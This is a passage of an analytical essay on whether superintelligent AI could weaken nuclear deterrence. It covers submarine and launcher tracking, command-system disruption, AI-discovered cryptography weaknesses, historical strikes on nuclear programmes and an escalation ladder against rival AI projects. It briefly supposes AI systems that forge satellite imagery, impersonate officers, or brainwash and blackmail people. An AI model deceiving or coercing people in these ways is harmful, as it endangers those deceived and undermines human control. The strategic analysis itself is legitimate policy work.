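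Goldstein and Salib reply that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. Better AI can extract more from a recording, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone. The submarine's owner can also use AI. The Modern War Institute essay proposes underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, so that a searcher would find many apparent submarines. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not follow.

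An attacker would also have to find every submarine at sea at about the same time. That is very hard against the American fleet, but less hard against a country that keeps only one or two submarines on patrol. An attacker can sometimes track submarines without being able to detect them everywhere in the ocean. According to the Modern War Institute, some Chinese analysts have suggested using large numbers of underwater drones to follow American submarines as they pass through narrow waters. The US Navy managed to follow Soviet missile submarines for long periods during the Cold War, which is some reason to be cautious about assuming that submarines will stay hidden.

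### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia, China and North Korea put many of their land-based missiles on trucks that can leave their bases and hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think AIs might be able to locate all of these trucks. This seems more plausible than locating every submarine. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, trucks this heavy can use only some roads, and an AI could check every image as it arrived. Lieber and Press used North Korea as their example of a country whose launchers are increasingly exposed.

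Past attempts to destroy mobile missile launchers have gone poorly. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and could not confirm that it had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors are far better now, but so are decoys. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use dummies that resemble real equipment on cameras, radar and heat sensors. Crews can also move a launcher after a satellite has detected it, or hide it in a tunnel.

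Fearon draws here on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike. Such results usually concern a problem's hardest cases, and an attacker may need only a good approximation. The argument from decoys is stronger because it does not depend on the limits of computing. If a decoy gives off the same signals as a launcher, no analysis of the data can tell them apart.

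### Disrupting command systems

An attacker that cannot find the weapons might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. It could break into the command network, jam its communications or deceive the people who run it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "fog of war machine", an AI that creates elaborate deceptions to hide what a state is doing. The AI might insert false images into a satellite feed, or imitate a senior officer's face and voice.

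The usual defence is to air-gap the system, or keep it physically separate from outside networks. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons rely on simple, old technology and are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though an AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders. States also prepare for losing contact with their forces. Each British prime minister, for example, writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Fearon notes that the damage from an attack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone restored the links.

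Air gaps are not perfect, as the Stuxnet malware showed when it reached Iranian centrifuge controls that had no internet connection. People are another weakness. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch in the United States, so assassinating the president could delay a response. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail anyone, but he doubts that nuclear security would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

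### Missile defence

If a state could shoot down everything fired at it, it would not need to find its enemy's weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues include such a shield among their possible superweapons. Fearon thinks it would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. An opponent could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or send weapons into a partial orbit so that they arrive from an unexpected direction. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon expects a near-perfect shield to encourage states to smuggle weapons into enemy territory in advance.

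Present missile defences are far from able to stop a large nuclear attack. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, which it built to stop a few North Korean missiles. President Trump's Golden Dome programme aims to stop much larger attacks. But even a defence that let some missiles through could matter if a first strike had already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles.

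### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence, since he uses "AGI" for everything from present language models to superintelligence. He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything physics allows, no defence is worth building, and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI work everywhere at once. He finds it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

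Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small country needed a powerful ally to survive a great power's attack. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an invasion without such an ally. Thousands of extra American warheads would not change this, provided some of North Korea's would survive an attack. He infers that even enormous AI-driven economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

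In a conflict between nuclear powers, each side tries to prevail by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war than the other will. How much each side cares about the outcome therefore matters at least as much as how strong it is. A state defending its own territory will usually accept more risk than one trying to take it. Nuclear weapons give a state less protection for its interests far from home, where it has less at stake. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

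A disarming strike would require many thousands of steps to go right at once, on the first attempt. Engineers can make a national air-traffic system reliable by running it and correcting its faults, but nobody can rehearse destroying another country's entire nuclear force. An AI could simulate the strike, but only from assumptions that no one could check. Fearon therefore doubts that it could give a leader a trustworthy probability of success.

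Destroying every weapon in a nuclear arsenal would require a very high success rate against each one. In an invented example, if an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the attempts were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Weapons to destroy | 90% success against each | 99% success against each | 99.9% success against each |
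| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | under 0.01% | 2% | 67% |

In practice the attempts would not be independent. One unexpected decoy design could make many of them fail, but one flaw in a command system could also disable many weapons at once. Attacks on command systems are so worrying because the attacker might need to succeed only once instead of hundreds of times.

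The defender can also respond by building decoys, separating its command systems more strictly from other networks and finding new ways to deliver its weapons. It can choose where to send its launchers at random, which no AI can predict without further information. Several of these measures cost little compared with the attacker's task, and they work even for a state that has no advanced AI of its own. Because a single warhead can destroy much of a city, only a few of the defender's warheads need to survive an attack.

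Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are now, but he expects the threatened state to adapt, at some expense and danger. He thinks a leader would be unlikely to order a premeditated strike even with better odds, because the gain would rarely justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

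### Faster research and smaller arsenals

In Fearon's argument, the defender always has time to respond. The most serious challenge to this comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". If an AI compressed twenty years of weapons research into one, a state working at human speed might still be designing its countermeasure to the first new sensor when the third one appeared.

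Fearon answers that turning ideas into working weapons takes time. This would slow the leading state, and satellites would probably detect thousands of new interceptors or a network of sensors across an ocean. The trailing state also has to build defenses, but its best protection is that it can do much of this work before any superintelligence exists, such as installing air gaps and making its movements unpredictable. Its government would have to take the danger seriously early enough to do so. Fearon's point about delay is weakest for a purely digital attack, which would need no factories and give little warning.

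His point about testing mostly holds. The leading state could try a new sensor on its own submarines and a new interceptor against its own decoys, but it could not test everything together against an enemy that was hiding and reacting. But a superintelligence that had been right about everything else might persuade a president to trust its estimate of how the systems would perform together.

Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia and the United States each had thousands of warheads available for military use, China had about 600 and North Korea about 50. In the table, an attacker that succeeds 99% of the time against each weapon has a 2% chance of destroying all 400 weapons, but an 82% chance of destroying all 20. Missile defence widens the gap. Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of the enemy's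 warheads and the defence stops 90% of the rest, so each warhead has a 0.5% chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is about 37% for an arsenal of 200 and about 90% for one of 20.

Fearon's argument is most convincing for Russia and the United States, and fairly convincing for China, whose arsenal is growing. He uses North Korea to show how much a small arsenal can achieve, provided the weapons can survive. North Korea would find that hard to ensure against a superintelligent opponent. Even so, a 90% chance of escaping retaliation leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city, which most leaders would think far too high.

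Some cheap countermeasures are dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened states to consider giving more people authority to launch, or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system for passing on launch authority if a nuclear attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such measures would help preserve deterrence against a superintelligence, but would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

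### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Part of Fearon's case depends on secure communications. Submarines and some mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio, and he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make those links impenetrable. He suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. About fifteen months after his chapter appeared, AI companies showed that some widely used encryption was weaker than people had thought.

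On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of the government's national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attack by quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

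This casts doubt on the assumption that defenders will see a new capability coming. The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics, but probably few people outside the two companies and the government expected the news. Repairs also take longer than discoveries. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, and are now aiming for the first half of 2027. The NSA warns that some equipment may need new hardware because its built-in security checks are difficult to update. A state that made such a discovery about a rival's military communications and kept it secret could have months or years to use it.

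None of this shows that nuclear command is vulnerable. American law counts systems used for military command as national security systems, but the NSA did not mention nuclear forces or say which national security systems depend on the affected cryptography. Breaking a code might let an enemy read messages or perhaps forge them, but it would not reveal where a submarine was or physically prevent it from firing. Random codes on paper also have no mathematical structure to attack. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher is unbreakable if its key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused.

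Two companies made such discoveries separately, so an advantage that rests on a mathematical insight may not belong to one country for long. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

### When leaders misjudge their own deterrent

Many people assumed the worst before they knew much about the findings. They quickly concluded that current encryption was at risk, and the price of bitcoin fell, even though the government had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Segal, 2026, *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Military planners in Beijing or Moscow would have had even less information. They knew that Washington had learned of weaknesses it would not describe,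 and they would expect it to offer the same reassurance if it were secretly exploiting them.

Such impressions matter because, as Karl Mueller warns, even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. But he argues that, for deterrence, the actual pace and effects of AI matter less than what leaders believe about them. He cites Japan, which entered a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation.

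The Soviet Union feared something similar in the early 1980s. Its intelligence services ran a programme called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack, though the United States was not preparing one. A 1990 review for the American president, declassified in 2015, describes a KGB computer model that compared the two countries' strength. Its users assumed that the United States might attack if its lead became decisive. In November 1983 the Soviet military put some forces on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

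Fearon argues that nobody can test a disarming strike. That should make a leading state hesitate, but it is less reassuring for the trailing state, which cannot test its deterrent either, because the only full test would be the attack it fears. A 90% chance of destroying the rival's arsenal may be too low for a cautious leading state to risk a strike, yet high enough to give the rival a reason to act before the chance rises further.

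## What past attacks on nuclear weapons programmes show

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from attempts to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. In those cases too, a government feared that a new technology would turn the balance of power against it, and had to decide whether to act before the technology was ready. The cases show what governments considered, what they tried first and how much time they gained. We cannot use them to estimate how likely a trailing state would be to attack an AI project, because there are few of them and nearly every attack was on a country without nuclear weapons.

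### Strikes on great powers that governments considered and rejected

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Some Americans called for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. Such calls continued in the 1950s, according to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

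A US attack on the Soviet Union would almost certainly have been nuclear, since American war plans relied on atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army. President Truman's advisers considered preventive war in NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950, and rejected it. They doubted that atomic bombing would make the Soviet government surrender and expected that its army could still overrun most of Eurasia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Eisenhower raised the idea privately in 1953, but his administration ruled it out the following year. The United States had also held back before 1949, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. A target without nuclear weapons can deter a preventive attack if it can do enough damage in other ways.

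Hendrycks and colleagues write that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but scholars dispute that. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell argued that the Western powers should use their nuclear monopoly to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, threatening war if necessary. He seems to have expected Moscow to give in. After he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted a war before the Soviet Union got the bomb. He later denied having supported preventive war, then acknowledged in a 1959 BBC interview that he had been prepared to go to war if the threat failed. His proposal was therefore closer to compellence than to a surprise attack, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because he accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being ready to carry it out.

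In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy took a strong personal interest, partly because he feared that China's type of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had a bomb. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for military targets, and Taiwanese saboteurs who would infiltrate the mainland to destroy key plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev was not interested.

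American officials thought the military risks of an attack on China's nuclear programme were too high. A State Department study also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month. The United States proved able to tolerate a nuclear-armed China, but that would be less reassuring to a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent.

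The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, after the two countries' troops had fought over an island in a border river. This case is the closest to a superintelligence crisis because both sides had nuclear weapons, although China had only a few. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack. A Soviet defector later wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had wanted a massive nuclear strike on China, but the defector's account was second-hand. The American government signalled that it opposed an attack, and China agreed to border talks, which began in October.

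Historians disagree about whether Moscow was preparing to strike or only trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If it was a bluff, it partly worked, because China agreed to negotiate but kept its weapons and went on building more. A trailing state that threatened to attack an AI project might likewise get talks about the project without ending it.

### Sabotage and air raids, 1942–2007

During the Second World War the Allies tried to deny Germany heavy water, a rare form of water that German physicists needed for their reactor design. The main source was a Norsk Hydro plant in Norway. French agents removed its stock in 1940, shortly before Germany invaded the country. A British commando raid failed in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain wrecked the production equipment in February 1943, but the Germans repaired it within months. In November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds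 of bombs on the plant, which Fuhrmann says set production back another few months. When Germany tried to ship its remaining heavy water home in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

These attacks probably did little to delay a German bomb, because Germany had already decided in 1942 not to make the huge industrial effort needed to build one. The Allies did not know this, and feared the programme was much more advanced than it was.

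Israel used other means against Iraq before it bombed the Osirak reactor. It pressed France, which was supplying the reactor, to change or cancel the deal. In April 1979 saboteurs damaged reactor parts in a French port town, and in June 1980 an unknown killer murdered an Egyptian scientist in Paris who worked for Iraq's programme. Most accounts attribute both attacks to Israel. Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but caused only minor damage. According to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024), Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981 when earlier steps had not gone far enough.

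The raid destroyed the reactor, and France then refused to give Iraq's nuclear programme any more help. Supporters of the raid believe it kept Saddam Hussein from having nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

Iraqi sources that became available later point to a different conclusion. In *Revisiting Osirak*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She described Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. The raid therefore made Iraq much more determined to build a bomb, although losing the reactor forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite gross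 inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

Iraq was at war with Iran and did not hit back at Israel in 1981. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in revenge, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union wanted to help. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but none came close. American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants in the same war, but missed many targets and did not attack other sites because the United States did not know about them.

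Israel's other raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had done much less before this raid than before the one in Iraq. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush thought his air force could do it easily, but declined because he expected a severe political backlash to an attack without warning. Israel did not want to wait until the reactor was operating.

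Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and denied that the building had been a reactor. Israel said nothing officially for more than ten years, so neither government had to respond in public. There is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack. Al-Kibar is the best example of a preventive strike that worked, but the conditions were unusually good for the attacker. The target was one unfinished building, and the Syrian government depended on foreign help and preferred to pretend that nothing had happened.

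### Stuxnet

Iran's nuclear programme has been a target for longer and in more ways than any other. Dissidents revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. European governments began negotiating with Iran in 2003, and the UN Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. While the sanctions were in force, the Stuxnet malware changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

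Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials who spoke to reporters claimed a delay of up to two years, but other experts thought the delay was a few months at most, since Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Iran expanded its own cyber forces afterwards, and American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in these years.

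The 2015 nuclear agreement set Iran back further. Iran took some 13,000 centrifuges out of service, about two thirds of those installed, and gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. It reversed these cuts after the United States withdrew in 2018, gradually building its enrichment back up and eventually reaching a purity of 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

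American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet for a sixth round of talks on June 15, 2025. Israel attacked Iran two days earlier, bombing nuclear sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States bombed the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, along with Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on June 24.

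Estimates of the damage differed widely. The White House's *Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) included a statement from Israel's atomic energy commission that the strikes had set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons by many years. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first strikes. President Trump said he attacked partly to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The second war had other aims too, but it is hard to reconcile with a delay of many years.

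Five months into that war, officials and experts believed that the strikes had significantly slowed the programme but not ended it, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The biggest uncertainty is what happened to the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. That would be enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has not let inspectors back in, so the agency cannot say how large the stockpile is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Experts think that most of it is under the rubble at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks.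 American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still reach it.

The bombing may also have made Iran more interested in a weapon. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that the case for building one was growing in Tehran. In July, satellite images showed repairs at two sites, including a mountain complex that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* noted that there was no sign of restoration at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan.

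The war has also driven both sides back to negotiation. In June 2026 they agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). No final settlement followed. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported that further talks through Qatar had ended without a breakthrough by November 2 and that the war had damaged the world economy. On December 5 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was ready to return to diplomacy if Washington accepted seven demands, and equally ready for a new war. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands* links those demands to reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for much of the world's oil. Fuhrmann's survey, written more than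 a decade earlier, mentioned that Iran might retaliate against an attack by closing the strait.

### What the statistical studies found

The main quantitative study of why states attack nuclear programmes is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). It covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two governments' foreign policies diverged.

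The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so it lies almost three standard errors from zero. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. That confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether another reasonable model would produce a different estimate.

The study found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that concern about international condemnation made no apparent difference. Two features of the study limit how much the first finding should worry a leading state that relies on threats of retaliation to protect its AI projects. The study left out targets with nuclear weapons, so it measured only the effect of conventional retaliation. It also counted serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks, so a strike that a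 government planned and then cancelled because of the risk of retaliation would still count as a case.

Fuhrmann's case histories contain several cancellations of this kind. Indian leaders repeatedly planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation. The Clinton administration was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme in 1994, but worried about the military consequences and settled for a diplomatic agreement. A reasonable reading is that a severe enough threat will make a government consider an attack whatever the consequences, and that the expected consequences then affect whether it goes ahead.

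Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied whether attacks work, using 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that gained time came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

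Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarised both studies in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought Israel and the United States were less likely to attack Iran than the news suggested, because neither had fought a direct war with it. They also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran's facilities were dispersed, some might be secret, and Iranian engineers could rebuild them. That second prediction has held up fairly well. Israel did attack in June 2025, but by then it had the history of direct fighting that the theory requires, having exchanged missile and air strikes with Iran in 2024.

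In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country with a rudimentary programme may decide that rebuilding is too difficult and expensive. One that is partway there may either give up or press on. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has more invested in continuing, so an attack may speed up its programme. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to establish much more than that. Syria and Iran fit it reasonably well. Iraq fits less well, because its programme was at an early stage and the attack still strengthened its resolve.

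### Nuclear weapons, retaliation and covert action

No state is known to have used nuclear, biological or chemical weapons to destroy a nuclear programme. The table shows one difference between the cases in which the Soviet Union or China was the target and the rest.

| Target | Outcome | Did the other side consider nuclear weapons? | Could the target retaliate with them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
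| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | No attack | Yes | Not before 1949, then increasingly |
| China, 1960–64 | No attack | Yes | No |
| China, 1969 | No attack | Reportedly | Yes, on a small scale |
| Germany, 1942–44 | Sabotage and bombing | No | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | Air raid | No evidence | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Air raid | No evidence | No |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Cyberattack | No evidence | No |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Air strikes and war | No evidence | No |

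In these cases governments considered using nuclear weapons only against the Soviet Union and China, and they attacked neither. Germany was also a great power, but the Allies were already at war with it and did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Governments repeatedly attacked weaker countries' programmes, and conventional weapons or sabotage were enough. Because those attackers had little reason to consider nuclear weapons, the fact that they didn't use them is not evidence about how a state would treat the United States or China.

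There are also too few cases to rule out much. Even if the 16 attacks were independent and similar to each other, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 17% (at the 95% confidence level), though none of them involved it. For the three Soviet and Chinese cases, finding no attack is compatible with a true attack rate of up to 63%. The reasons governments gave for holding back are more informative than the count.

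Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Dimona is a partial exception to the rule that attackers choose targets that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel already had nuclear weapons and did not use them, but the missiles had missed, and Washington was pressing Israel hard to stay out of the war. The attack shows that a nuclear arsenal does not deter every strike on a nuclear site, but it is weak evidence of what Israel would have done if the missiles had wrecked the reactor.

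Attackers tried covert action before bombing in Norway, Iraq and Iran, but not in Syria. In the early 1960s, American officials also had an option to sabotage China's programme. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig (2024) compiled a dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and found that assassination was the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. Other governments mostly did no more than condemn the attacks, and whether they responded depended on whether the target complained. Secrecy therefore helps both sides avoid a larger conflict, as it did in Syria. It also makes any count too low, because people outside the two governments may never hear about a successful act of sabotage.

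### How well the comparison fits AI

The most important difference is that the likely target of an attack on an AI project is a nuclear power. Few past cases involved such a target. The 1969 crisis and the later years of the debate about the Soviet Union ended without an attack, and the missiles Iraq fired at Dimona in 1991 missed. Fuhrmann and Kreps's three factors would make an American attack on a Chinese project look fairly likely: the two countries fought each other in Korea, China is autocratic, and their foreign policies diverge. But the factors come from a study of countries without nuclear weapons, so they leave out China's nuclear arsenal, which would probably matter most to an American president.

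AI also advances faster than nuclear programmes did. American officials debated for about four years whether to attack China's programme, and Israel spent several years on diplomacy and sabotage before it bombed Osirak. A government facing an intelligence explosion might have only months, so it could skip some of these steps. A short delay also matters more when progress is fast. The few months the Allies gained by bombing the Norwegian plant meant little in a war that lasted nearly six years, but a similar delay could reverse the order of two leading AI powers that are two or three months apart. Even modest sabotage is therefore more attractive than the nuclear record suggests, provided the attacker is close enough behind to use the time.

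A trailing state would find a rival's AI project harder to destroy than a nuclear programme. Enriched uranium takes years to produce and can't be copied, yet Iran's stockpile seems to have largely survived two bombing campaigns. Model weights fit on a few portable drives, and a company can keep copies in several countries. Chips are more like uranium or heavy water because they are scarce and physical. Destroying enough of them would slow further training, but the leading state could still run its existing model on whatever hardware remained.

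The leading AI projects are also commercial, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many of the world's most powerful corporations are paying for them. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve millions of customers, so attacking it would do a lot of unrelated damage. But civilian status has not protected nuclear sites. Osirak was a civilian reactor under international safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. The owner of a destroyed data centre would have good business reasons to rebuild it, and might be harder to stop than Iraq was. France could end Iraq's hopes of a new reactor by withdrawing its help. No single foreign supplier has that much power over the United States, though China still depends on imports for some of its best chips.

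Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis would put the United States and China at the advanced end, where an attack is most likely to increase the target's determination. The target's government might take direction of companies that now compete with each other and move their work to hardened, secret sites, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after 1981. The attacker would then know less about the next project than it knew about the first.

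Attackers have often been badly informed. The Allies overestimated Germany's progress, and in 1991 the United States did not know about some of Iraq's plants. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect rivals to see AI projects fairly well for now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A trailing state could then make either mistake. It might go to war over a project that was nowhere near superintelligence, as the Allies attacked a German bomb programme that hardly existed, or it might bomb the data centres it knew about while the decisive work continued elsewhere.

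## The means short of nuclear weapons, and why force usually comes last

A trailing state can try to stop a rival's superintelligence project in many ways before it considers bombing. Strategists often rank such options on an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts from mild to extreme. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularised the idea in *On Escalation* (1965), with 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, gives a much shorter ladder for AI. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and kinetic (physical) attacks on data centres with bombs, missiles, drones or troops. At the top are broader hostilities, in which a state attacks or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

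Diplomacy and export controls come below all of these, because states use both in ordinary peacetime rivalry. The table includes them, and its last column is a judgement about what a nuclear-armed leading state would probably do.

| Step | Purpose | Visibility | Can the attacker undo it? | Likely reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomacy | Agree on limits, learn the rival's intentions | Open or private | Yes | Counter-demands or delay |
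| Export controls | Slow the project by withholding chips and equipment | Open | Mostly, unless the target has found substitutes | Trade retaliation, smuggling, home-made chips |
| Espionage | Learn how far the project has got, or copy it | Hidden | No, the stolen knowledge stays stolen | Arrests, expulsions, tighter security |
| Covert sabotage | Delay the project or spoil its results | Hidden, perhaps permanently | Partly | Investigation, tighter security, sabotage in return |
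| Overt cyberattack | Interrupt the work | Obvious effects, deniable author | Often | Cyberattacks in return, sanctions |
| Kinetic attack | Destroy chips, buildings or power supply | Obvious | No | Military retaliation |
| Broader hostilities | Force the leading state to give up the project | Obvious | No | War |

### From talks to open war

Talks require little of either government. The two may agree on limits, and each learns something about what the other would find intolerable. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. But a trailing state in a hurry has little bargaining power, because the leading state gains by letting talks drag on while it trains its system.

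Export controls work slowly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to hold back Chinese AI over years. A new ban would do little against a rival months from superintelligence, because the rival would already own the chips it needed. China also has less to withhold from the United States than the United States has to withhold from China, apart from rare-earth metals and some other materials.

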